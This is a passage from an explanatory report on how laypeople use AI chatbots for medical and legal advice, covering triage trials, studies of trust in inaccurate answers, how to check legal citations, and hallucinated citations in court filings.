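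Like the man with the headache, the first participant left out how suddenly the pain had begun. That doesn't fully excuse the reply, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a warning sign however it starts. GPT-4o cited both of those symptoms when it told the other participant to go to hospital. A doctor who read the first message would have been worried already and would have asked about the onset. The user omitted one fact and the model misjudged the facts it had, but the user can't tell these two failures apart.

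In two other conversations, the model focused on a single term in the user's message that wasn't central to the case, "Saudi Arabia" in one and "pre-eclampsia" in the other. In two more, it first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details, so giving more detail isn't always safer. One chatbot recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number, an error that a British user could at least notice.

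Some participants corrected the chatbot. One, working on a case of renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), saw that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, steered it back and reached the correct conclusion. Another held back some information and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. This is a real way to test a diagnosis, but it is dangerous if the symptoms are urgent. Others made it harder for the chatbot to help by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Two participants seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

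### Old models and acted patients

The trial tested older models. OpenAI told the New York Times that it has phased out the tested model and that its current ones are much better at answering health questions, according to the version of the article in The Star, *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. The company also said that current models are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That could be a large improvement, but it is hard to judge without knowing how often the old model asked. If it asked in 2% of conversations, a rise to 12% would still leave most people's accounts as incomplete as before.

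Newer models know more medicine, but the old ones could already name a relevant condition 95% of the time when they had the whole case, so greater knowledge can't add much there. Most of the improvement would have to come from better conversations. Greater knowledge could help more with choosing the course of action, which the models alone got right only 56.3% of the time. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, by a GP who worked on the trial, responds to the objection about newer models by saying that studies of them suggest the same problems remain.

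One such study tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of conditions. The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but its advice wasn't urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within a day or so, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the same test also found that ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

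OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect normal use, in which people are supposed to add context through follow-up questions (Advisory Board, 2026). A single reply is indeed weak evidence of how a long conversation would go. But this defence depends on users knowing what context to add, and many of the Oxford participants didn't. Someone told they can wait a day or two also has little reason to continue the conversation.

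The other main objection is that the Oxford participants were acting. They earned £2.25 each and had nothing to lose, and a person in pain would probably try harder. But the participants had every relevant fact on the page in front of them, while the man with the headache has to notice for himself that the pain peaked within a minute.

An experiment with 500 people suggests that real patients also tell a chatbot too little. Participants described headaches or flu-like symptoms, believing that either a chatbot or a doctor would read their reports. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) reports that the descriptions written for the chatbot were less useful for judging urgency, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time. They were also shorter, averaging 229 characters instead of 256, a small difference but enough to lose a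 detail such as "suddenly". The researchers suspect that people leave out particulars because they expect an AI to match them to a standard pattern.

### Chatbots that ask first

Doctors don't expect patients to know which facts matter. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* compared doctors' written replies to patients with those of chatbots. The doctors' first reply was often a series of questions. The chatbots usually gave a ranked list of explanations with a few questions mixed in, which are easy to skip when they come with an answer.

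Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of having a chatbot ask questions before it suggests diagnoses. The researchers recruited Fitbit users in the United States, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation about their own symptoms with one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot. The plain version behaved like an ordinary chatbot and let users decide what to mention. Two versions worked through the standard questions that doctors learn to ask, and the other two chose their own questions. Each version ended by listing possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the top five included the diagnosis that the participant said a clinician had given them.

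The four versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate than the plain version. The two that asked standard questions included the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions did so 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. One of the four showed the user a list of diagnoses after every message and still beat the plain version, so the benefit seems to come from the extra facts rather than from making people wait for an answer.

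This is good evidence that questions reduce the first of the Oxford trial's two losses. It doesn't address the second, because the study scored the chatbot's list rather than what people concluded from it. A list of five conditions is also more likely to include the right one than the one or two that the Oxford participants named. Only about one participant in eleven reported a clinician's diagnosis, and the plain version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model. But the study compared different instructions to a chatbot, and there is no obvious reason why a newer model would need the missing facts any less. According to Breda and colleagues, none of the major consumer chatbots required more information before suggesting diagnoses.

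Google has also tried a history-taking chatbot on 98 patients at a clinic in Boston, up to five days before their appointments. Its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six, as Live Well News reported in *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group. Someone at home deciding whether to see a doctor also has no doctor watching the conversation and no appointment already booked.

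A trial that began in Lahore in July 2026 comes closer to addressing the problems found in the Oxford trial. In Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, 220 people are due to use either standard GPT-4o or a version that must ask questions before listing the possible conditions, how likely each is and where to seek care. The questions address the missing facts, and the fixed layout is meant to stop people overlooking the answer. The trial should finish in July 2027. A larger Chinese trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared AI with ordinary web searches among 6,360 people. It ended in July 2025, but its results don't seem to be out yet.

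### When the chatbot agrees

People often have a diagnosis in mind before they ask. If the man already believes he has a migraine, he may describe the symptoms that fit one, and a chatbot that agrees is then partly repeating his own opinion.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested how people react to such agreement. Each of 81 participants read eight short cases, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose again. The researchers made the recommendation confirm the participant's choice in four cases and contradict it in the other four, regardless of which diagnosis was right.

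Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence from 4.46 to 5.42, while contradiction barely lowered it, from 4.42 to 4.34. They decided faster after agreement, taking 2.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 after contradiction. The study mainly tested whether a warm, human-like voice would influence participants more than a flat, mechanical one. It found no sign of that, although participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy.

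Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the lopsided change in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes. But a rational person could react in much the same way. Suppose she is 60% sure of her diagnosis and thinks the other two possible diagnoses are equally likely. She believes that the AI is right 70% of the time and favours neither wrong answer when it errs. If it agrees with her, she should become about 88% sure. If it disagrees, she should switch to its diagnosis and be about 54% sure of that. Her confidence in her final answer would rise by about 28 percentage points in the first case and fall by only about 6 in the second.

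More worryingly, the AI's agreement raised people's confidence by almost a full point even though it was assigned at random and carried no information. Ordinary chatbot users are in a similar position when their own wording leads the chatbot to agree with them. The participants were mostly under 35, came largely from the researchers' personal networks and judged invented cases, so the size of the effect may differ for people with real symptoms. A frightened patient might cling harder to a reassuring answer, or might trust their own body over the AI.

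### Giving a fuller account

A user can copy much of what the better versions of SymptomAI did by answering the standard questions before asking anything else: where the symptom is, when and how it started, how bad it is, what it feels like, whether it is constant or comes and goes, what makes it better or worse, and whether they have any existing conditions or risks. Doctors also ask about other symptoms. A person who answers all of these will include facts whose importance they don't understand. The man would have included the fact he left out if he had answered when and how his symptom started.

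It also makes sense to tell the chatbot to ask its questions before it offers an explanation. The SymptomAI versions differed in their written instructions, so typing a similar instruction may give a user some of the same benefit, though the study didn't test that. Leaving out one's own theory helps keep the answer independent of it, so "What could cause this?" is a better question than "Is this a migraine?" "What else would you need to know to rule out something dangerous?" is better still. None of this is a reason to delay calling an ambulance for a sudden, severe headache or trouble breathing.

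These habits also apply to law. The tenant should give the state she lives in, the date she received the notice and its exact wording, and ask what would change the deadline. If she writes only that she has three days to leave, her question already contains the mistake.

When a user leaves out facts, the answer's tone rarely shows it, but other signs can. The chatbot may give a firm answer to a two-line message without asking any questions, assume something the user never said, or base its whole reply on one incidental word. Conditions in the answer, such as "if the pain came on gradually", are especially useful because the user can check them against what happened.

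Users can also test the advice by describing the same problem in different words in a new conversation. If the advice changes from rest to hospital, as it did between the two Oxford participants, some detail in the wording matters a great deal, and the user should treat the problem as urgent until they know which detail it is. Unchanged advice is only mildly reassuring, because both descriptions may leave out the same fact.

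## Judging an answer by reading it: medical and legal advice

Suppose a user has given the chatbot every relevant fact and has its reply. Before she looks anything up, she can read the reply and judge whether it seems right. Most people do this anyway, but it protects them only if someone who doesn't know the subject can tell wrong answers from right ones by reading them.

### How laypeople rate inaccurate medical answers

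Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer patients. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Four doctors then judged whether all the information in each AI answer was accurate, and could choose "maybe" for claims that were debatable or depended heavily on the situation. The researchers counted 56% of the answers as accurate and the other 44%, which most of the doctors had marked "maybe" or worse, as inaccurate.

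The researchers recruited 300 people online, 100 for each of three experiments. Each person read ten questions with one answer apiece, drawn at random from 30 answers by doctors, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate ones. In the main experiment nobody knew who had written what. These are the average ratings from the 96 people who passed the screening:

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
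|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ratings calling the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trust and completeness, and rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the inaccurate AI advice as the other advice they read.

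The comparison between the two AI columns is the one that matters to someone who wants to contest an AI's answer. The accurate answers did slightly better than the inaccurate ones in every row, but no difference was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the validity ratings give a d′ of about 0.5, in the same low range as the car buyers' sensitivity. A reader who rejected only the answers she thought invalid would keep about 38 of every 44 inaccurate ones.

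The experiment may understate how well readers can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. An answer counted as inaccurate even if three doctors marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate, so some of the "inaccurate" answers were only debatable. The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. When Shekar and colleagues later compared doctors who knew the source with doctors who didn't, only those who knew rated the AI's answers as less accurate than the human ones. Some of the answers in the right-hand column were therefore probably acceptable, and nobody could have told those apart from the accurate ones.

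Still, one published example shows how hard it can be for a layperson to spot a bad answer. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied in one sentence that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. That sounds sensible and cautious to someone who has never heard of either procedure, and it doesn't indicate that the patient has the wrong operation in mind.

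Current models are far better than GPT-3 and make fewer mistakes, but there is little reason to think their remaining mistakes are easier to spot. They may well be harder to spot, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

### Who wrote an answer and whether it is right

The closest comparable study in law is *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 288 people in total. The researchers wrote 18 short cases on British traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions people had asked on Reddit. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, answered all 18, and three specialist lawyers each answered the six in their own field.

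In the first experiment, 100 people rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on each piece of advice. Those who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Those who did know gave 7.42 and 7.30, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, 78 new people who didn't know the source gave averages of 7.08 for ChatGPT and 6.82 for the lawyers. The preference for ChatGPT therefore seems to be real, but it is half a point or less on a nine-point scale and appears only when people don't know the source.

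The third experiment asked 110 people to rate how likely it was that a lawyer or an AI had written each text. If one text of each kind was picked at random, there was a 59% chance that a participant had rated the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants in the medical study did no better than chance, and were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Professional training doesn't necessarily help. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 45 psychologists and psychotherapists couldn't tell AI advice on mental health from advice by experts.

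Schneiders and colleagues tested whether people could tell who wrote an answer, which is a different skill from telling whether it is right. They didn't assess the accuracy of the advice, so the people who preferred ChatGPT's may have been making a mistake or choosing the better answer.

Perfect skill at spotting AI text would not help much either. Suppose a fifth of chatbot answers and a tenth of lawyers' answers are wrong. Someone who identifies every author correctly will know that a chatbot's answer has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, but not whether a particular answer is wrong. A person who has just asked a chatbot a question also already knows that the chatbot wrote the reply.

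In one of the planning cases, a council had refused a homeowner permission for a coloured metal fence and told them to put up a basic timber one. ChatGPT advised them to comply. The lawyer explained that they needed no permission if the fence met certain requirements, which limit its height but not its material or colour. This exemption did not apply if the house was listed or stood in a national park or conservation area. A participant who correctly guessed which answer came from an AI would still not know whether to build the fence.

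### Fluency, technical wording, length and a familiar name

A feature of the text can help a reader judge an answer only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones, or vice versa. Most features that people notice are about equally common in both.

Fluency is the most tempting cue for judging an answer, but it did not separate accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones in the medical study. Participants said they understood the AI's answers better than the doctors', which were often clipped and full of abbreviations. But they said they understood the inaccurate AI answers about as well as the accurate ones (4.48 and 4.58 out of 5), and the two groups of answers did not score significantly differently on a standard readability formula. Being easy to follow makes a correct answer more useful, but it also increases the danger of a wrong one.

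Technical wording may mislead people in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's legal advice was harder to read than the lawyers', by an index based on long words and sentences, and people were more willing to act on it. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, though they didn't test this. In the fence case, ChatGPT gave an expert-looking citation to section 106 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990. That section covers agreements between councils and people who want to develop land, and has little to do with the colour of a fence.

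Length is no better a guide. The doctors' medical answers averaged 47 words, the accurate AI answers 44 and the inaccurate ones 40. These differences could easily be due to chance. In the legal study, people preferred the shorter advice, which averaged 124 words to the lawyers' 170.

A familiar name seems to affect trust, but there is less evidence on whether it should. In the last of their three experiments, Shekar and colleagues randomly told each participant that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in accurate AI answers from 4.10 to 4.55 and had no significant effect on trust in inaccurate ones. Readers may have sensed a difference in quality that the label brought out, but the result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested eight questions for each of three kinds of answer, and about one in 24 tests will look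 significant by chance.

Many people meet AI through a company's or hospital's own website, where they may take its answers as the organisation's word. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to such systems and found hardly any studies of how branding affects trust in them. They describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The airline's name did not make the answer accurate, but it gave the customer an organisation to hold to account, and a tribunal found the airline responsible.

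### Doubting, checking and relying

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism, verification and reliance, which other researchers often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source, which may not reveal an error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person does.

The tenant could go wrong at any of the three. She might never doubt that she has to leave in three days. She might doubt it, look it up on a page about another state and find nothing wrong. Or she might find the right page, suspect that the chatbot was wrong and still leave because she is frightened of her landlord. Someone who saw only that she had moved out couldn't tell which of these had happened, and most studies have the same limitation. The reviewers classify all 18 studies in their table as examining reliance, but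 only six as examining checking and two as examining doubt.

Most people have at least some doubt about generative AI in general. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), and 70% thought generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check its output at least some of the time, and a quarter mentioned comparing it with other sources. People were describing their own habits, so they probably overstated how much they check.

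Eleven per cent of them said they check an answer when it looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts something they know. The true share is probably higher, since the question didn't prompt for that reason. Kelley and colleagues point out that people with this habit will skip the check when an error is hard to see. In the medical ratings, readers called 87% of inaccurate answers valid, which suggests that someone who checks only what looks wrong will check few of the answers that need it.

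Some people in the survey had stopped checking because the AI had earned their trust over time. That would be reasonable if they found out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't find out. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of the questions with an AI for up to five minutes each. The researchers assigned the AI an answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the group. In the fifth, the AI could argue for either answer, whatever its record.

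When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38% of the time, which the researchers treat as equally persuasive. So unless they were told the correct answers, people learned nothing about the AI's reliability from four conversations in which it was wrong every time. Medical, legal and tax advice mostly comes without such feedback because it is a credence good, meaning that people can't easily judge its quality even after they receive it.

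Jones and colleagues also looked for a "truth advantage", meaning that it is easier for an AI to argue for a true answer than a false one. It appeared only when people were already very confident of their own answer. There was none when the AI simply stated an answer without discussing it. This is partly because the researchers picked questions that people tend to get wrong. In a trial run, students got only 47% right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. People should do better on subjects where their intuitions are sound, but the tenant's intuition that a three-day notice means three days is mistaken.

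### Disclaimers and stated confidence

Chatbots commonly display a notice that they can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found that such general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, medical students who saw the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" were no less likely to take its diagnostic advice than students who saw no warning.

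A warning that AI can make mistakes probably tells most people nothing new. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues that people also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, and that some may read an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more.

The more basic problem is that the same warning appears under right and wrong answers. Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong. If all 100 come with a warning, an answer with a warning has a 10% chance of being wrong, which is no more than the user knew before. Suppose instead that the chatbot expresses doubt in 6 of the 10 wrong answers and in 14 of the 90 right ones. An answer with doubt then has a 30% chance of being wrong, and one without has a 5% chance. The user can focus on checking the 20 answers with doubt instead of all 100.

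Stated confidence can therefore be useful if it varies with accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues cite research in which matching the wording of an AI's explanations to the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's real accuracy. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that first-person expressions of uncertainty can reduce over-reliance when people search for information. But a reader can't tell from the text whether a particular chatbot's stated confidence varies with its accuracy. GPT-3's answer about lung surgery hedged on whether the operation would succeed, but not on whether it was the right operation.

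If a general notice has to appear, its wording could be more helpful. People in the survey by Kelley and colleagues disliked statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred prompts to double-check the result. Several wanted to know how to do that. They were rating phrases rather than using a chatbot, so the survey didn't test whether the wording they preferred makes people check.

### When the AI declines to answer

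An AI could also decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini got only 46 of its 122 least confident answers right. If it had declined to answer those questions, it would have withheld 76 wrong answers and 46 right ones.

Whether that helps also depends on how people treat the advice they do get. They might take silence on some questions as proof that the AI is sure of the rest. Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 people make eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation and could then change their minds. The AI advised one group on every decision, but showed the other group "No advice available" on two of the middle four. The researchers then compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received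 advice.

Among people who didn't consider themselves financial experts, 68.1% accepted the advice if the AI had sometimes declined to give any and 73.4% if it never had, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own expertise highest, 53.3% accepted the advice if the AI had sometimes declined and 38.2% if it never had. This group found the selective AI less tiring, and the researchers think this kept them listening. There was no sign that the AI's declining to advise made them more confident in the advice it did give. People's actual scores on the questions made no difference to their reaction.

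The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether people became better or worse at rejecting bad advice. The AI also declined at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. For laypeople, the result is mildly reassuring, since trust in the remaining answers did not surge. Declining would have to help mainly by keeping wrong answers from people. But it also withholds right answers from people who need them, and a person with a sudden headache is better off being told to go to hospital than getting no advice.

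### Signs that do justify suspicion

Readers with no training can spot some errors, and contradictions are the easiest to see. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers that contain noticeable inconsistencies. Jones and colleagues found that the AI could not always argue coherently for false answers, so questioning a chatbot about its reasoning will sometimes expose a problem.

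A layperson also knows more than the chatbot about their own situation. The tenant knows which state she lives in, when she received the notice and what it demands. If the reply discusses English law or a notice to fix damage, she can reject it without knowing any California law.

Another warning sign is an answer that repeats the user's own mistakes. In one of the traffic cases, the user wrote that their father had broken section 5(1)(a) of "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT used the phrase as though it were the name of a statute and built its advice on it. The lawyer said that the user presumably meant the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. A reader who doesn't know the right statute can still notice that the only name in the reply is the one they supplied.

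Cited sources help readers judge an answer more than an explanation does, but they don't show that the answer is right. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people rely less on incorrect answers that cite sources, probably because sources make checking easier, while explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A citation is of little use if nobody opens it, and a chatbot can invent one.

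A coherent answer that fits the user's circumstances and cites a statute can still be wrong, as the advice about the three-day notice might be. The user's potential loss is therefore a better reason to check an answer than its appearance. The tenant should look up the deadline even if she finds no fault in the reply, but she needn't check a suspicious sentence about something she will never act on.

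### What training achieves

Research on fake news gives some hope that training could help. Schneiders and colleagues cite a study in which a short interactive session made people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, and they propose similar training to help people recognise AI-written text. But knowing that an AI wrote something doesn't show whether it is correct, and training people to recognise AI output has had uneven results. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) notes that training helps people to spot AI-generated video, but that its effect with text depends on the topic.

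General lessons about AI's unreliability seem to make people warier without making them more discerning. In research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, measures that drew attention to sources increased people's scepticism towards AI but didn't reduce the influence of particular pieces of AI misinformation. Telling people where a system tends to fail worked better. In one study, such descriptions helped people catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. A legal equivalent might be a note that a chatbot often confuses the rules of different states. But someone has to measure those failures first, and the note may be out of date once a new model is released.

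Practice with feedback also works up to a point. Participants who learned the right answers soon stopped trusting an AI that was always wrong, but they did so by learning its track record. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, a user who knows its record has reason to trust it most of the time, but the record doesn't help her identify the wrong answers. She can test it on questions whose answers she already knows, though those are likely to be easier than the ones she needs help with.

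## Checking legal advice against its sources: people without lawyers in court

Finding legal advice convincing is a poor sign that it is right, but a layperson can do more than read it. Legal advice usually rests on published cases and statutes, and checking it against them means asking four questions in order:

1. Does the cited case or statute exist? A layperson can usually find out in minutes, free of charge, by typing the citation into an official website or a free database such as CourtListener.
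2. Does it say what the chatbot claims? Answering this takes more patience than training, though an untrained reader may mistake the losing side's argument, or a dissenting judge's opinion, for the court's decision.
3. Is it still good law here? Legislatures amend statutes, courts overrule earlier cases, and a rule from one state may not apply in another. Statutes are the easier half, because legislatures publish the current text. Until the end of 2024, for example, California gave tenants five court days to answer an eviction case instead of ten, and a chatbot may repeat the old figure. For cases, lawyers pay for a citator, a service that flags later decisions rejecting or limiting an earlier one.
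4. Does it fit these facts? This usually takes training, because it depends on which differences between two situations a judge would care about.

If the chatbot gives no source, the user can ask for one. If it still gives none, the user can't do any of these checks.

### One citation, four checks

Suppose the tenant misses the deadline for answering her landlord's eviction case, and the court enters judgment against her. A chatbot drafts a request to set the judgment aside. The request states that courts must excuse late filings by people without lawyers, and cites Haines v. Kerner, 404 U.S. 519 (1972). The draft is invented, but the cases in this example are real.

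The numbers refer to page 519 of volume 404 of the US Supreme Court's reports. She types them into CourtListener, and a case with the right name and year comes up.

The opinion takes a few minutes to read. A prisoner in Illinois, acting without a lawyer, had sued over his time in solitary confinement, and the lower courts had dismissed his case. The Supreme Court revived it because judges must hold a complaint written without a lawyer to less strict standards than one drafted by a lawyer. The opinion does not address missed deadlines, so she has found a serious mistake in her draft without any legal training.

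She points this out, and the chatbot now writes that the court must read her papers generously because she has no lawyer. That is a fair summary of Haines, so she checks whether the case is still good law. The Supreme Court repeated the rule in 2007, in Erickson v. Pardus. But Haines also quotes an older test for when a judge may throw out a complaint, and the Court had abandoned that test two weeks before Erickson, in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly. Someone who reads only Haines can't tell that the rule is still good law but the test is not.

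Haines is also about federal courts, but her case is in a California court. In Rappleyea v. Campbell (1994), the California Supreme Court wrote that representing oneself is not a reason for exceptionally lenient treatment. She might find that decision through a free list of later cases that cite Haines, but the list has many thousands of entries.

The facts of Rappleyea may help the tenant, although the case at first appears to defeat her request. The defendants, who had no lawyer, filed their answer late because a court clerk had told them the wrong fee, and they won. If the tenant was late because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline, a lawyer could argue that both were honest mistakes about procedure. The landlord's lawyer would reply that a clerk works for the court and a chatbot doesn't. California judges can set aside a judgment for an excusable mistake if the person asks within a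 reasonable time, and no later than six months. To judge whether her mistake is excusable, she would need someone who knows how local judges decide such requests. Staff at a court's free self-help centre can explain the procedure and the forms, but they won't act as her lawyer.

### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that an AI made up. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the latest count as 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are few such cases, all things considered.

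Most of the database's US entries involve people without lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 self-represented litigants among 1,492 US entries in October 2026, or 59%. The share was nearly the same in October 2025, when Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found 160 US cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list that also includes suspected and disputed cases. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 entries to people representing themselves, and 24 of the entries come from employment tribunals.

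These shares cover only people who were caught. An invented case enters Charlotin's database only if someone notices it, a court addresses it and Charlotin learns of the decision. Charlotin describes the full set of fake citations as "necessarily wider". If nobody defends a claim, or a judge dismisses it for another reason, an invented case in the papers may never come to light. The shares also can't show that laypeople make more of these mistakes than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents each group files.

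Errors that the first check would find are probably detected more often than others. Anyone can show that a case doesn't exist, but a real case cited for more than it supports looks much like the weak arguments lawyers made long before chatbots. The decline during 2026 could therefore mean that there are fewer errors or that the remaining ones are harder to see.

Lawyers skip the second check too. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his court filing did not exist. The cases were real, but he corrected the filing only by removing the quotation marks, which left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the court ordered him to pay $2,500. In an Oregon case that Vaquill AI summarises, a lawyer's side deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they were cited for, which the court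 called a cover-up. Anyone who finds a false citation also has reason to doubt the statement it supported.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found that AI research tools sold to lawyers also hallucinate, at rates of 17% to 33%. Those tools have probably improved since. But Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the law firms in the US cases were solo practices or small firms. This suggests that many of these failures come from a shortage of time and help, which is usually worse for people without lawyers.

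### More people suing without a lawyer

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) studied how many people go to court without a lawyer. They analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding cases brought by prisoners. They also used 46 million docket entries, which record each document filed and each order made in a case.

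For almost two decades, about 11% of the cases involved someone representing themselves. The share was still 11.4% in fiscal year 2023, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers stayed roughly level, so there is no sign that many people dropped their lawyers for a chatbot, though new clients could have replaced some who did.

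Nearly all the growth in self-represented cases came from plaintiffs. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, cases with a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy had no unaffected group to compare with. They infer AI's role from when, where and in what kinds of case self-representation increased. The increase began after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, following years of stability. In all but six states, there were more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before AI, so a change in local policy is an unlikely cause.

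The type of case provides stronger evidence. Shah and Levy sorted 86 case categories by how often people had represented themselves before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in the half where this was already common, which includes civil rights and foreclosure, but barely moved in the other half, which includes patents and product liability. Courts publish a standard complaint form for people without lawyers for 63% of cases in the first group and none in the second. This fits with a chatbot's ability to turn a beginner's story into a document in the expected format.

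Shah and Levy also ran 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged rose to 1.0% for 2023, 3.5% for 2024, 10.5% for 2025 and 18.0% for the first months of 2026. The 2026 figure is 36 of 200 complaints, a sample small enough that the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. The complaints came from an archive that includes lawyers' work and underrepresents people without lawyers, so the share among self-represented litigants is probably higher.

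Shah and Levy don't claim to prove that AI caused the increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they give too little weight to hardship and politics. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025, federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of the public also cut back on enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alone dropped or weakened 42 enforcement actions by October.

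Debt is a poor explanation for this increase, because people sued by lenders are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. The retreat of federal agencies could well explain part of the rise in 2025, but not the three-point rise in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, before the change of administration. AI is probably a large part of the cause, but nobody has measured how large. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts argues in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that people use AI to write everything, so finding it in complaints doesn't show that the cases would otherwise have stayed out of court.

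### AI drafting in Bay Area courts

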